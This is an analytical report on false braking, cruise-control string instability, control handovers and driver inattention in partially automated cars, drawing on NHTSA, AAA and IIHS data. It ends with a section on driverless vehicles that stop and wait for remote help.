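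The closing file, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars. Tesla supplied 25,731 reports and NHTSA had received 1,182 itself, for a total of 25,900 without duplicates. None described a crash or an injury. The file also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicles. If that count covers all the reports, about one car in 200 had a report, with an average of seven per car.

In a typical event, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of that range, is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Many complaints mentioned fast, sunny roads with shadows on the surface. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* cites a Washington Post analysis in which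 about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example when an oncoming truck was in the distance.

NHTSA attributed the braking to adaptive cruise control, which is also part of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. The braking did not occur when these features were off. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that is always active and gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes. The Philadelphia Inquirer had described the problem as a fault in emergency braking, which suggests that the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

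One possible cause is Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone, which are more prone to distance errors. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data matched this change, but other things that happened at about the same time may also explain it.

Publicity explains part of the rise in complaints about phantom braking in Teslas. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, NHTSA received 34 complaints over 22 months and 107 over the next three months. About 250 more arrived in the two weeks after the Washington Post reported on the problem in early February 2022, raising the rate from about eight a week to about 125. The cars cannot have become 15 times worse in two weeks, so most of this jump must have come from drivers who had just learned that they could complain. The earlier rise is harder to interpret because it began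 a few months after the loss of radar, but also days after Tesla recalled Full Self-Driving software over a glitch that could cause phantom braking.

The later fall in complaints is ambiguous for similar reasons. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking. Complaints had more than doubled to 758 by 4 May, according to a letter from NHTSA (2022) to Tesla, although many may have described older events. They later almost stopped, with 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Better software would explain this, but so would fading publicity, or drivers who had stopped using the feature and so had no new braking to report. One Pennsylvania owner told the newspaper that his Model Y had dropped from around 70 mph to 40 about eight times, and that he no longer used cruise control on his monthly drive to Philadelphia.

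NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the investigation did not mean that no safety defect exists. The absence of crashes supports the decision to some extent. If one failure in 10,000 caused a crash, a rate invented for illustration, the 25,900 reports would have included two or three crashes. The true number of failures was probably much higher, because many drivers never report them. However, The Philadelphia Inquirer mentioned at least one report of an injury in 2022, which does not appear in the final count.

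### Trucks and cars with false emergency braking

In May 2023, NHTSA began investigating automatic emergency braking on about 250,000 of Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks from 2017 to 2022. It had 18 complaints and no known crashes at the time. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023) describes trucks braking without warning, sometimes briefly and sometimes to a complete stop in the lane. When NHTSA's test centre drove one of the trucks towards a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches in the road, the truck braked hard. Daimler replied that the test did not represent real driving.

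In October 2025 NHTSA moved the case to its second stage, an engineering analysis (EA25006). By then it had 347 reports from separate vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), 24 of these involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. NHTSA describes them as reports that may relate to the defect, so it has not established that false braking caused each crash.

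NHTSA is investigating false activations of automatic emergency braking in the Honda CR-V and Accord. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance news site, puts the number of vehicles at around 3 million. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a smaller case covering two other Honda models.

| Vehicles | System that braked | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports of a crash |
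|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |
| Daimler trucks | Emergency braking | About 250,000 | 347 | 24 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Emergency braking | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Emergency braking | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |

The share of reports that involve a crash is a poor measure of danger, because it depends on how many harmless events people report. There was one report for every 27 Teslas but only one for every 720 trucks. Truck drivers may not report mild braking, in which case the 7% of truck reports that involve a crash would overstate the danger. The crash counts are harder to dismiss. The trucks had 24 reported crashes, while the Teslas had none, though there were nearly three times as many of them. However, trucks cover far more miles a year, and the oldest of these trucks had been on the road four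 years longer than the Teslas.

Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. That may well be true, and the remaining few may have caused the crashes. NHTSA's analysis suggests that the design of the braking system matters. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system failed at similar rates, but a fourth system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models of truck.

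Honda responded that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers either could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both accounts can be true, because a system can work as its designers intended and still brake without cause, just as an autopilot can surprise its crew without malfunctioning.

### How hard, how long and who is behind

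Braking is dangerous mainly because of the vehicle behind. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) and the one in front brakes for no reason. The table shows how long the second vehicle takes to hit the first if the second driver does nothing and the first vehicle does not speed up again.

| What the vehicle in front does | Time to collision from 45 metres behind | Time to collision from 20 metres behind |
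|---|---|---|
| Loses 5 mph in one second | 21 s | 9 s |
| Loses 15 mph in two seconds | 8 s | 4 s |
| Brakes hard (6 m/s²) towards a full stop | 3.9 s | 2.6 s |

The first row matches Daimler's description of most false activations, and the second is a typical Tesla event. In both, a driver 45 metres behind has time to notice and needs to slow only a little. In the third, a driver at that distance who looks away for the first two seconds has less than two seconds left and must brake almost to a standstill. The same false detection can therefore be harmless or deadly, depending on how hard and how long the system brakes.

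An easy override also helps. If the driver in the second row presses the accelerator and regains the lost speed over the next three seconds, the gap shrinks by about 17 metres in total, so a follower 20 metres behind would narrowly avoid a collision even without reacting.

Emergency braking is a harder problem for designers because it exists for moments when the driver has not reacted or has reacted wrongly. If a light touch on the accelerator cancelled it, a driver who pressed the wrong pedal in a panic would cancel it too. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Daimler how hard and how long the system can brake, whether it holds the brakes after a full stop, and whether a driver has to release the accelerator fully before pressing it to override. The agency gave Daimler until 13 July 2026 to submit its own assessment of the causes and the risk.

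Braking as a precaution against real traffic can make a collision more likely when that traffic is behind the vehicle. In 2024 NHTSA investigated sudden braking by vehicles of the driverless-taxi company Zoox after rear-end collisions, and eventually counted four crashes and three injuries. Zoox then recalled the software in 258 of its driving systems. According to NHTSA (2025), the vehicles could brake hard when, for instance, a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind.

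### Braking, releasing and braking again

Some drivers complain of repeated braking on one journey. This can happen when the car's estimate of danger hovers around the threshold for braking. Suppose the system scores the scene ahead from 0 to 1 several times a second and brakes whenever the score is above 0.5. A distant shadow produces the scores 0.48, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.52. The differences are only sensor noise, but the car brakes, releases and brakes again.

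Engineers call this chatter, and the usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using separate levels for switching on and off. If the car starts braking only above 0.6 and stops braking only below 0.4, the four readings no longer cause any change.

| Reading | One threshold at 0.5 | On above 0.6, off below 0.4 (brakes off at the start) | On above 0.6, off below 0.4 (brakes on at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
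| 0.48 | Off | Off | On |
| 0.53 | On | Off | On |
| 0.49 | Off | Off | On |
| 0.52 | On | Off | On |

Starting to brake at a score of 0.6 instead of 0.5 delays the response to a real obstacle. If the score for a stopped lorry rises by 0.2 a second as the car approaches, the delay is half a second, and at 30 metres a second the car travels 15 metres in that time. If braking at 6 m/s² from the earlier point would have stopped the car just short of the lorry, starting 15 metres later means the car hits it at about 48 km/h. The lower level for releasing the brakes also keeps the car braking for a while after the danger has gone.

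A designer can avoid the late start by setting the car to brake at 0.5 and release at 0.4. With the same four readings, the car starts braking at 0.53 and does not release. This replaces two short false brakings with one long one, which is less jerky but may be worse for the vehicle behind.

Separate levels help only against noise that changes from one reading to the next. If a shadow looks so much like an obstacle that its score stays at 0.7 for two seconds, the car brakes with either design. The complaints to NHTSA do not show how often each kind of error happened, since a driver feels only the brakes. In the truck case, NHTSA has asked for evidence that could show which kind occurred, including the conditions for entering and leaving each stage of braking.

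### How a slowdown grows along a line of cars

When a car brakes for nothing, the cars behind it have to slow down too. If each one slows by a little less than the car in front, the disturbance dies out. If each slows by a little more, it grows. For an initial drop *d* that changes by a factor *g* at each car, the drop *n* cars back is

*d* × *g*ⁿ

If a car slows by 10 mph and each car behind it slows by 10% more than the one ahead, the tenth follower slows by 10 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 26 mph. In a line travelling at 60 mph, the nineteenth follower would have to stop. Its driver would see a traffic jam with no visible accident, roadworks or other cause.

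Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass back along it, and string unstable if they can grow. Adaptive cruise control can be string unstable if it responds too slowly for the gap it keeps. It normally aims for a fixed time gap, so the target distance shrinks as traffic slows. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, the target shortens by 4.5 metres when the car in front slows by 3 metres a second. A car that takes 1.5 seconds to match the new speed closes up by the same 4.5 metres and needs no further correction. With a gap of 0.8 seconds, the target shortens by only 2.4 metres, so the same car ends up 2.1 metres too close. It then has to drive slower than the car in front until the gap reopens, and the next car has to respond to this larger drop in speed.

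### What tests of commercial cruise control found

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car through planned changes of speed, at both its shortest and its longest distance setting. The researchers could not see the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a simple model to each car's behaviour:

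acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − target gap) + *k*₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The model also includes a delay before the car responds to the vehicle ahead. With these fitted values, all seven models were string unstable at both settings.

The result was not close. A general stability condition in Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, shows how far off the cars were. Without the delay, it reduces for this model to

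*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

where *T* is the time gap in seconds. The fitted values give between 0.3 and 0.9 for the 14 combinations of car and setting, when at least 2 is necessary. One of the cars, a full-size sedan, had a time gap of about 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting. With everything else unchanged, it would need about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, and more road for every car.

Gunter and colleagues then put seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car, all at the shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked more than the one before, and the last fell below 25 mph, the speed at which its cruise control switches off and returns control to the driver. The drop in speed grew by about 23% per car, from 6 mph to 25 mph. At that rate, a 10 mph drop in a line at 60 mph would stop the ninth car. The model had predicted a smaller drop, so calculations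 based on it may be too optimistic.

Some disturbances shrink as they pass down a line of cars. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, had earlier found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable but could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length. In the fitted model for the sedan, growth depends on how often a swing in speed repeats. A swing that repeats about every 30 seconds grows by roughly 27% at each car, whereas one that repeats every six seconds shrinks by about two-thirds. Rapid changes in speed may therefore annoy the people in the car without reaching far down the line. A brief drop in speed that the driver quickly overrides should also fade at first, while a long slowdown is more likely to grow.

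Later tests of commercial systems mostly had similar results. Korbmacher and colleagues review tests of five cars on a Swedish track and ten on a Hungarian one, both of which showed clear amplification of speed changes. The cars in the Swedish test took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react. In another test, seven cars with cruise control and lane centring drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines longer than three or four cars became too unstable to be safe when speeds fluctuated. In a larger database of tests, short time gaps between cars led to amplification and longer ones reduced it. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow reactions to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride. Noise also slows reactions because the software needs time to filter it out. Gunter and colleagues included that time in their delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds.

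It is less certain whether cruise control is worse than a human driver. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that it often is. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024), which reanalysed the Swedish and Hungarian data, found that manual driving in the Swedish test damped disturbances in 87.5% of its estimates. But in a 2008 Japanese experiment, 22 people driving round a circular track at a steady speed produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers and cautioned that cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do. Most of the cars in these tests are from 2019 or earlier. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting the motion of lines of vehicles, still relies on earlier tests when it states that some production systems amplify disturbances.

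Amplification also slightly weakens the evidence from the Tesla complaints. NHTSA considered whether the gap between a Tesla and the vehicle directly behind it shrank enough to cause a collision. If a drop of 15 mph grew by 10% at each car, the tenth car back would have to slow by 39 mph. A driver who crashed there would have no reason to suspect a Tesla several hundred metres ahead, so the crash would not appear among the 25,900 reports. Such crashes are probably rare, because the drops were short and drivers usually cut them shorter, but their frequency can't be estimated from complaints.

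## Handing control back and forth in driver assistance

When the last car in Gunter and colleagues' line slowed below 25 mph, its cruise control switched off and the driver had to manage the speed. Partial driving automation also hands control back to drivers, and drivers often take over because the system is handling a situation badly. Most handovers are trivial, but they become dangerous when the driver is not ready, and a driver who has seldom had to step in may be less ready.

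### A week in Los Angeles traffic

In October 2024 the American motoring organisation AAA drove five new cars around Los Angeles for a week to see how often drivers had to step in. *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) describes the test. "ADA" stands for active driving assistance, AAA's term for partial driving automation. All five cars could steer, follow traffic and brake to a stop. The Honda Accord, Mazda CX-30 and Volkswagen Atlas required the driver's hands on the wheel, while the Ford F-150 and Lexus RX allowed hands-off driving on highways their makers had mapped.

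Each car covered about 342 miles in 16 hours, at an average of 21 mph. The drivers left the system in control as long as it was safe to do so, and pressed a button whenever the system did something abnormal or they had to take over. They recorded 533 events, on average one every 3.2 miles or 9.1 minutes, and intervened in 451 of them.

| Type of event | Events | Driver intervened | Hands-on cars: one every | Hands-off cars: one every |
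|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response to a vehicle cutting in ahead | 199 | 179 | 6.7 miles | 15.0 miles |
| Poor lane centring | 151 | 110 | 8.4 miles | 22.9 miles |
| Failure to move off again after a stop | 71 | 71 | 14.6 miles | 688.5 miles |
| Steering or speed control switched off | 57 | 55 | 21.7 miles | 68.8 miles |
| Poor braking | 43 | 30 | 27.6 miles | 114.7 miles |
| Other | 12 | 6 | 113.3 miles | 229.5 miles |
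| All | 533 | 451 | 2.3 miles | 7.2 miles |

In 319 of the 451 interventions, the problem was a cut-in or involved lane centring or braking, and the system was still on. The driver had to recognise the problem and take control without being asked. Part of the system had switched off in only 126 cases, and in 71 of those the car was already standing still.

The hands-off cars had about a third as many events per mile as the hands-on cars, but this comparison leaves out the hands-off cars' 126 requests for the driver to take the wheel, one every 5.5 miles. If none of these requests coincided with another intervention, drivers of the hands-off cars had to act almost as often as drivers of the hands-on cars, every 3.3 miles compared with every 2.8.

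One model, the Mazda, also accounts for much of the gap. It had 218 events, half of the hands-on total, including 60 of the 71 failures to move off. Without it, the hands-on cars had an event every 3.1 miles. The two hands-off cars were also expensive models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hands-off operation or mapped roads.

The test has several other limits. The drivers were AAA's own staff, who had studied each system and were looking for faults. They also decided what counted as an event, and a cautious driver may brake for a cut-in that the car would have handled a moment later. AAA rotated six drivers through the cars, which makes the comparison between cars fairer but doesn't show whether the total is too high. AAA also didn't compare the results with unassisted driving, where drivers have to brake for cut-ins too.

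AAA set four of the cars to their shortest following distance because longer ones had attracted too many cut-ins in earlier drives. It set the Lexus to its second-shortest. A short gap leaves less time to respond to the vehicles that do cut in. AAA's fact sheet *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) advises owners to choose a distance that gives them more time, so their experience may differ.

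AAA also tested in one city, in heavy daytime traffic, with only one car of each model. The results are good evidence that these systems need frequent help in traffic jams, but the rates do not apply to open highways.

### One handover, step by step

A car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) with steering assistance and cruise control on. Just before a bend, its camera loses the worn lane markings. The system has reached a limit, but the driver may not yet have seen anything unusual.

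When a driver assistance system detects its own problem, it may sound a chime, change an icon or ask for hands on the wheel. AAA found that the hands-off cars usually gave no reason for such requests, which often came at worn markings or on faster bends. The driver must then look for the reason while steering. When the system does not detect the problem, such as when it mistakes a crack in the road for a lane line, it may steer the wrong way without any signal. Researchers call this a silent failure.

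A signal helps only if the driver notices it. AAA's testers found that drivers could miss icons and sounds, particularly when looking at the road. Even an attentive driver may therefore believe that the car is still steering, which is a form of mode confusion.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of how long drivers are occupied with other things. In a trial by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 29 people each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks, and cameras filmed them. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, was switched on but temporarily inactive for about an hour in total, or roughly 3% of the time it was on. Either the driver or the system could have caused the inactivity.

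In one group of ten, each spell of eating, handling a phone or similar activity with Pilot Assist lasted 15.9 seconds on average in the last two weeks, with a standard deviation of 21.4 seconds. A failure at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long spell than a short one. The average time from such a failure to the end of the spell is

(mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean) = (15.9² + 21.4²) / (2 × 15.9) ≈ 22 seconds

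Drivers glance up while eating or holding a phone, so most would notice a problem sooner. But the calculation shows why the average length of these activities understates how long a driver may stay occupied after a silent failure.

After noticing that the steering assistance has stopped, the driver has to take hold of the wheel and steer. The table shows how far the car drifts before the driver does so, if it goes straight on. A typical car has about 0.9 metres of space on each side within its lane.

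| Time until the driver steers | Distance travelled | Drift in a bend of 700-metre radius | Drift on a straight road, at 0.2 m/s sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 2.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 5.8 m | 0.6 m |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 16 m | 1.0 m |

The car reaches the lane line after 1.2 seconds in the gentle bend and after 4.5 seconds on the straight road. In the bend, a lapse of attention that would be harmless on the straight road can therefore put the car in the next lane.

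Drivers who know the automation can fail may still respond poorly when it does. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schwarz and others in which drivers turned to other tasks and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though they had been told to stay alert for one.

The driver then has to steady the car in its lane, match the speed of the traffic and work out which functions are still on. The design writer Donald Norman writes that a surprised supervisor struggles to get back in the loop, diagnose the problem and decide what to do. In a car these tasks overlap, because the driver has to steer while still diagnosing the problem.

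Finally, the driver decides whether to switch the system back on, which takes a few button presses and a judgement about whether the same problem will recur soon. The group in the Volvo trial that used automation most also spent the most time pressing buttons on the steering wheel, 2.7% of its driving time compared with under 1% in the other groups. Some of that time was probably spent operating the automation. Designers can avoid some of these handovers by letting the driver steer along with the system. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) contrasts this approach with trading control back and forth.

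### Drivers who stop using the system

A driver who often has to step in may decide that the system is not worth using. After road and track tests, IIHS warned that drivers whose cars seemed to brake erratically might stop using adaptive cruise control and lose any safety benefit it offered. Such disuse can be a reasonable choice when supervising the system is more work than driving.

The pattern is clearest on curves. Collision Repair Mag reported on an IIHS study in which drivers borrowed cars for four weeks. Volvo's Pilot Assist was 75% less likely to be on in the sharpest category of highway curves than on straight sections. Adaptive cruise control was 66% less likely to be on in the same Volvos and 72% less likely in a Range Rover Evoque. The sharpest category covered curves with a radius of less than 2,292 feet (about 700 metres), so it included the gentle bend in the example.

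CollisionWeek's *IIHS Research Indicates Curves Problem for Driving Automation* (2021) reports that either drivers switched off the assistance or it deactivated by itself, but the study could not establish which. Drivers who switched it off would have been avoiding the system where they expected trouble, whereas automatic deactivation would have handed back control where they had the least time to respond.

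Use of Pilot Assist also declined during the Volvo trial. Across all 29 drivers, it was on for about 28% of highway hours in the first two weeks and 16% in the last two. But some people drove much more than others, so a few heavy users strongly affect these figures. After adjusting for differences between groups and for repeated observations of the same driver, Reagan and colleagues found that the odds of using either Pilot Assist or cruise control fell by only 10%.

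Owners vary even more in how much they use these systems. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites a study of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, a hands-off system. Drivers never used it in 28% of the cars that had it. In nearly half of the remaining cars, they used it for less than 10% of the distance they drove on suitable roads. The usage figures don't show why. Some owners may have found the system troublesome, and others may have preferred to drive.

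Other drivers keep the automation on but disable the parts that annoy them. Reagan and colleagues describe interviews by Nordhoff and others with Tesla owners who used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Some had defeated the sensors that detect hands on the wheel, so they no longer got reminders to steer. This is both disuse and misuse, because the drivers rejected a safeguard while relying more on the system it was meant to protect them from.

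### Drivers who stop watching

The Volvo trial is better known for the opposite adaptation, in which drivers pay less attention as they get used to the system. Volvo's dealer updated the cars' software twice during the research, so Reagan and colleagues analysed three groups. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table gives the share of highway driving time that drivers spent eating, grooming, handling a phone, using the car's controls or doing similar things with their hands.

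| Group | Period | Hours with Pilot Assist | Other activity, driving manually | Other activity, with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | Weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| A | Weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | Weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| B | Weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | Weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| C | Weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% |

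In groups A and B, the share of time drivers spent on other activities while using Pilot Assist more than tripled within a month. Group A was more careful with the system than without it at first, and ended at about the same level as in manual driving. Group B also started cautiously but ended well above its manual level. From the beginning, group C was distracted about twice as often with Pilot Assist as without it.

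These percentages are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% amounts to roughly nine minutes among ten people, which a couple of drivers eating breakfast at the wheel could have produced. Group C supplied far more data, but the researchers had recruited its drivers by different rules and given them a training session that emphasised the benefits of the automation. These drivers also held a phone much more often than the others.

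Driving with both hands off the wheel drew the most attention. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported the first results from group A and later corrected them because of errors in coding the video. According to the correction, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In Reagan and colleagues' tables, however, 17 is the odds ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks. The comparison with the first two weeks gives an odds ratio of 9.6, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 33.

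Group A's hands-off time rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, a large relative increase, but 6.2% of an hour is less than four minutes. Group B kept its hands on the wheel almost all the time. Group C's hands-off time rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, and each spell lasted about four seconds, compared with 11 seconds in group A's last two weeks. The second software update had made the reminders to steer more insistent, which may explain the shorter spells.

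The two adaptations can also be hard to tell apart in averaged data. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers used Pilot Assist cautiously, judged it and stopped using it. Those who continued would then have been the drivers who trusted it most, so average attention would fall even if no individual became less attentive.

Reagan and colleagues cite a study of Tesla drivers in which the proportion of hands-free driving was much higher than in the Volvos. McDonnell and others found that after six weeks of practice, drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it. From the first test drive to the last, their workload with the system fell only on the simpler of two highways. These results need not contradict each other, because supervising a system can be hard work in difficult traffic and boring on an empty road.

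### Little sign of fewer crashes

If partial automation made driving much safer or much more dangerous, crash records should eventually show it. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate that analyses insurance claims, looked for an effect in the Nissan Rogue from 2017 to 2019 and in BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. According to IIHS (2024), forward collision warning with automatic emergency braking was associated with 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property in the Nissans and 13% fewer in the BMWs. Adding partial automation brought no significant further reduction for either make.

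Insurance claims include many minor car-park collisions, which automation designed for highways cannot prevent. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only crashes that partial automation could plausibly have prevented. These were crashes in which the studied car hit the rear of the car in front or unintentionally left its own lane.

On highways, Rogues with partial automation had about a quarter fewer crashes of both kinds than Rogues with only the corresponding crash-avoidance features. Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the system caused the difference in crashes, that difference should mostly disappear on these roads.

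| Crashes of Rogues with partial automation | Rate relative to Rogues with crash avoidance alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, highways | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Rear-end, low-speed roads | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 |
| Lane departure, highways | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
| Lane departure, low-speed roads | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
| Lane departure, highways in the dark | 0.57 | 0.35–0.94 |

The advantage was at least as large on the low-speed roads, so something else about the cars or their owners probably produced most of it. Headlights are one possible cause, since Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and their advantage in lane departures was largest in the dark. In the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane departures (ratio 0.89, interval 0.68 to 1.17). Cicchino could not examine their rear-end crashes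 because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking.

These results do not show that partial automation has no effect while it is on. Cicchino knew which cars had it but not whether it was in use at the time of a crash. If drivers use it for a share *u* of their highway miles, and it multiplies the crash rate on those miles by *m*, the overall ratio is

1 − *u* + *u* × *m*

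Cicchino cites an earlier study in which Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for 8% to 20% of highway miles, depending on the software version. If the BMW drivers used their system for 20%, the upper end of the interval, 1.17, corresponds to an 85% increase in lane departures while the system is on. The lower end is below what the system could achieve even if it prevented every lane departure while on. The BMW result is therefore consistent with both a very effective system and one that nearly doubles the risk. This calculation also assumes that the miles driven with assistance are otherwise average, but drivers tend to use it on straighter, easier stretches.

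Emergency braking is easier to evaluate because most drivers leave it on all the time. In the same data, Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on highways than Rogues without it. Emergency braking also leaves fewer crashes for partial automation to prevent. Cicchino calculates that only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstate highways. A system used for half of the miles driven on those roads could prevent at most about 3% of police-reported crashes.

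Changes in driving behaviour could add to this benefit or cancel it. Cicchino cites research in which hard braking was less common with Super Cruise than in manual driving under similar conditions. But IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) reports that drivers were substantially more likely to speed with cruise control or partial automation on, because many set a speed above the limit.

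The cars in the BMW and Nissan studies are now old, and newer systems may do better or worse. Cicchino also cites an analysis of General Motors cars, which found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between those with and without Super Cruise. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature like power windows. The evidence supports him insofar as nobody should buy it for safety, but unlike power windows, partial automation needs constant supervision.

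### The unsafe middle range

Wiener and Curry had suspected that equipment of intermediate reliability was a particular problem, and Norman argued in 1990 that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". Flemisch and colleagues similarly claimed that vehicles have an unsafe middle range between assistance and full automation. On this view, improving a driver-assistance system can make the car less safe until the system needs hardly any help.

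Simple arithmetic shows when this would happen. The number of uncaught failures is the number of times the system needs help multiplied by the chance that the driver doesn't provide it. The figures below are invented.

| The system needs help once in | The driver misses | Uncaught failures in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 in 100,000 | 6 |
| 10 hours | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 20 | 5 |
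| 100,000 hours | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |

From the first row to the second, the system becomes 60 times as reliable but the driver becomes 200 times as likely to miss a failure, so the car is less safe. After that, improvements in the system outweigh the loss of attention. The danger must eventually fall, because the driver can at worst miss every failure, but it need not rise first. If the driver in the second row missed 1 failure in 1,800 instead of 1 in 500, that row would have about 5.6 uncaught failures, and each improvement would make the car safer.

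In AAA's test, drivers had to intervene every 8 minutes with hands-on systems and every 24 minutes with hands-off ones. Both intervals are shorter than the half-hour that Bainbridge gave as the longest people can watch closely. In heavy traffic, these systems as a whole may fail too often to be in the middle range of reliability.

Particular kinds of failure are much rarer. The hands-off cars switched off steering or speed control once every 3.2 hours and braked poorly once every 5.4 hours. A commuter driving half an hour a day in such traffic would experience poor braking about every 11 days. Frequent cut-in problems might keep that driver alert, or the driver might only learn to watch the neighbouring lanes. The same car can be in the middle range for one kind of failure and outside it for another, and claims about levels of automation leave out this difference.

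The Volvo trial provides only weak evidence that drivers pay less attention as a system improves. The first update kept the automated steering working through curves and past exits where it had dropped out before. If better automation alone made drivers careless, group B should have been less attentive than group A. Group B spent more time on other activities with Pilot Assist, but it hardly ever let go of the wheel and was no more willing to use automation. Group C was the least attentive, but it also differed from the others in recruitment, training and highway experience.

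Time spent on other activities with Pilot Assist more than tripled in groups A and B within a month, which suggests how large the loss of attention could be. If the chance of missing a failure rose as much, that would cancel the advantage of a system that needed help a third as often, which is roughly the difference between AAA's hands-off and hands-on cars. But group C showed no such rise, and activities such as holding a sandwich may not make a driver much more likely to miss a failure.

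The crash studies don't settle whether there is a peak in danger, because the BMW data are consistent with an 85% increase in risk during use. A direct test would have to count how often the automation fails in ordinary owners' cars and how many of those failures the drivers miss. AAA measured how often the automation fails, but with trained staff. Reagan and colleagues measured what drivers did with their hands, which is only a rough guide to how many failures they miss.

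## Driverless vehicles that stop and wait for help

Driverless vehicles avoid the risk that a driver will miss a failure, but they also have nobody to hand control back to. When the software cannot determine how to proceed, the vehicle can drive on regardless, stop, or ask remote staff what to do. Stopping is usually safest for the people inside, but it can delay or endanger others on the road.

### Why other road users pay

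Under SAE's standard, a Level 4 vehicle is expected to reach a safe state, called a minimal risk condition, without help. On a freeway this usually means pulling over. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request for help went unanswered. A city street may have no free space at the kerb, so a driverless taxi may stop in its lane. Smith, a law professor, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that pauses in live traffic where a human driver would not should arguably count as Level 3. He has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state.

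Suppose a car blocks a lane in which ten vehicles arrive each minute and none can pass. A 30-second stop holds up five vehicles for an average of 15 seconds each, or 1.25 minutes in total. A three-minute stop holds up 30 vehicles for an average of 90 seconds each, or 45 minutes in total. The second stop is six times as long but causes 36 times as much delay, because both the number of vehicles and their average wait grow with the length of the stop. This invented example leaves out the time the line takes to clear.

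The company loses a few seconds of an assistant's time and perhaps makes a passenger late, but it doesn't bear the 45 minutes. As with an alert, the best threshold for stopping depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A designer who considers only the company and its passengers will therefore make the car stop more readily than one who considers everyone on the street.

Other people can also exploit a cautious design. In 2023, activists in California immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

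### How remote assistance works

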